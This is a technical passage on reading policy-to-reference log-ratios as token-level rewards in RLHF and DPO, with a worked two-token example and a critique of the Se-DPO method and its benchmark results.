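If the tuned model is soft-optimal for some reward, some comparisons are the same for every reward in the class. The difference in total reward between two responses to the same prompt equals the difference in their summed log-ratios. At a single prefix, the difference between two tokens' log-ratios equals the difference in their values, where a token's value is its own reward plus the soft value of what follows. In the example, starting with a is worth 0.620 more than starting with b under all three rewards in the table.

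PRIME trains its policy without any penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the policy is not soft-optimal for any known β, and the policy's log-ratio to the reference can't be read as a reward.

Log-ratios are not safe to compare across prompts because V(x) differs between prompts. If every response to a prompt earned a reward of 1, all their log-ratios would be zero, and the responses would look worse than "aa", which had a log-ratio of 0.643.

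Comparing tokens at different positions in a response is also unsafe, though people usually want token credit for that purpose. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) weight tokens in the DPO loss based on the size of their log-ratios and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. They argue that the normalising term at each position doesn't affect tokens' relative contributions within a response, because it depends only on the prefix. This is true of alternative tokens at one position, but tokens at different positions have different prefixes. They acknowledge elsewhere that token rewards aren't unique under shaping and adopt the log-ratio as a convention.

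This convention has had some success. With an 8-billion-parameter model and one source of preference labels, their method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6% and on Arena-Hard from 36.2% to 43.3%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. All three benchmarks score whole responses, so they test whether the weights are useful but not whether they show which tokens people cared about.

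The weights also have to change during training. Zhao and colleagues report that the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in DPO training overlapped by only 56% with those late in training. The variance of a token's log-ratio across later checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's uncertainty. A log-ratio from a single checkpoint may therefore be mostly noise where that uncertainty is high.

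Even without noise, the credit depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model in the example writes a second a after the first with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The rewards stay the same, with 1 at the end for "aa" and 0 for everything else. The log-ratios of the two tokens in "aa" change from 0.263 and 0.380 to 0.362 and 0.065, so the first token now appears to matter more than the second.
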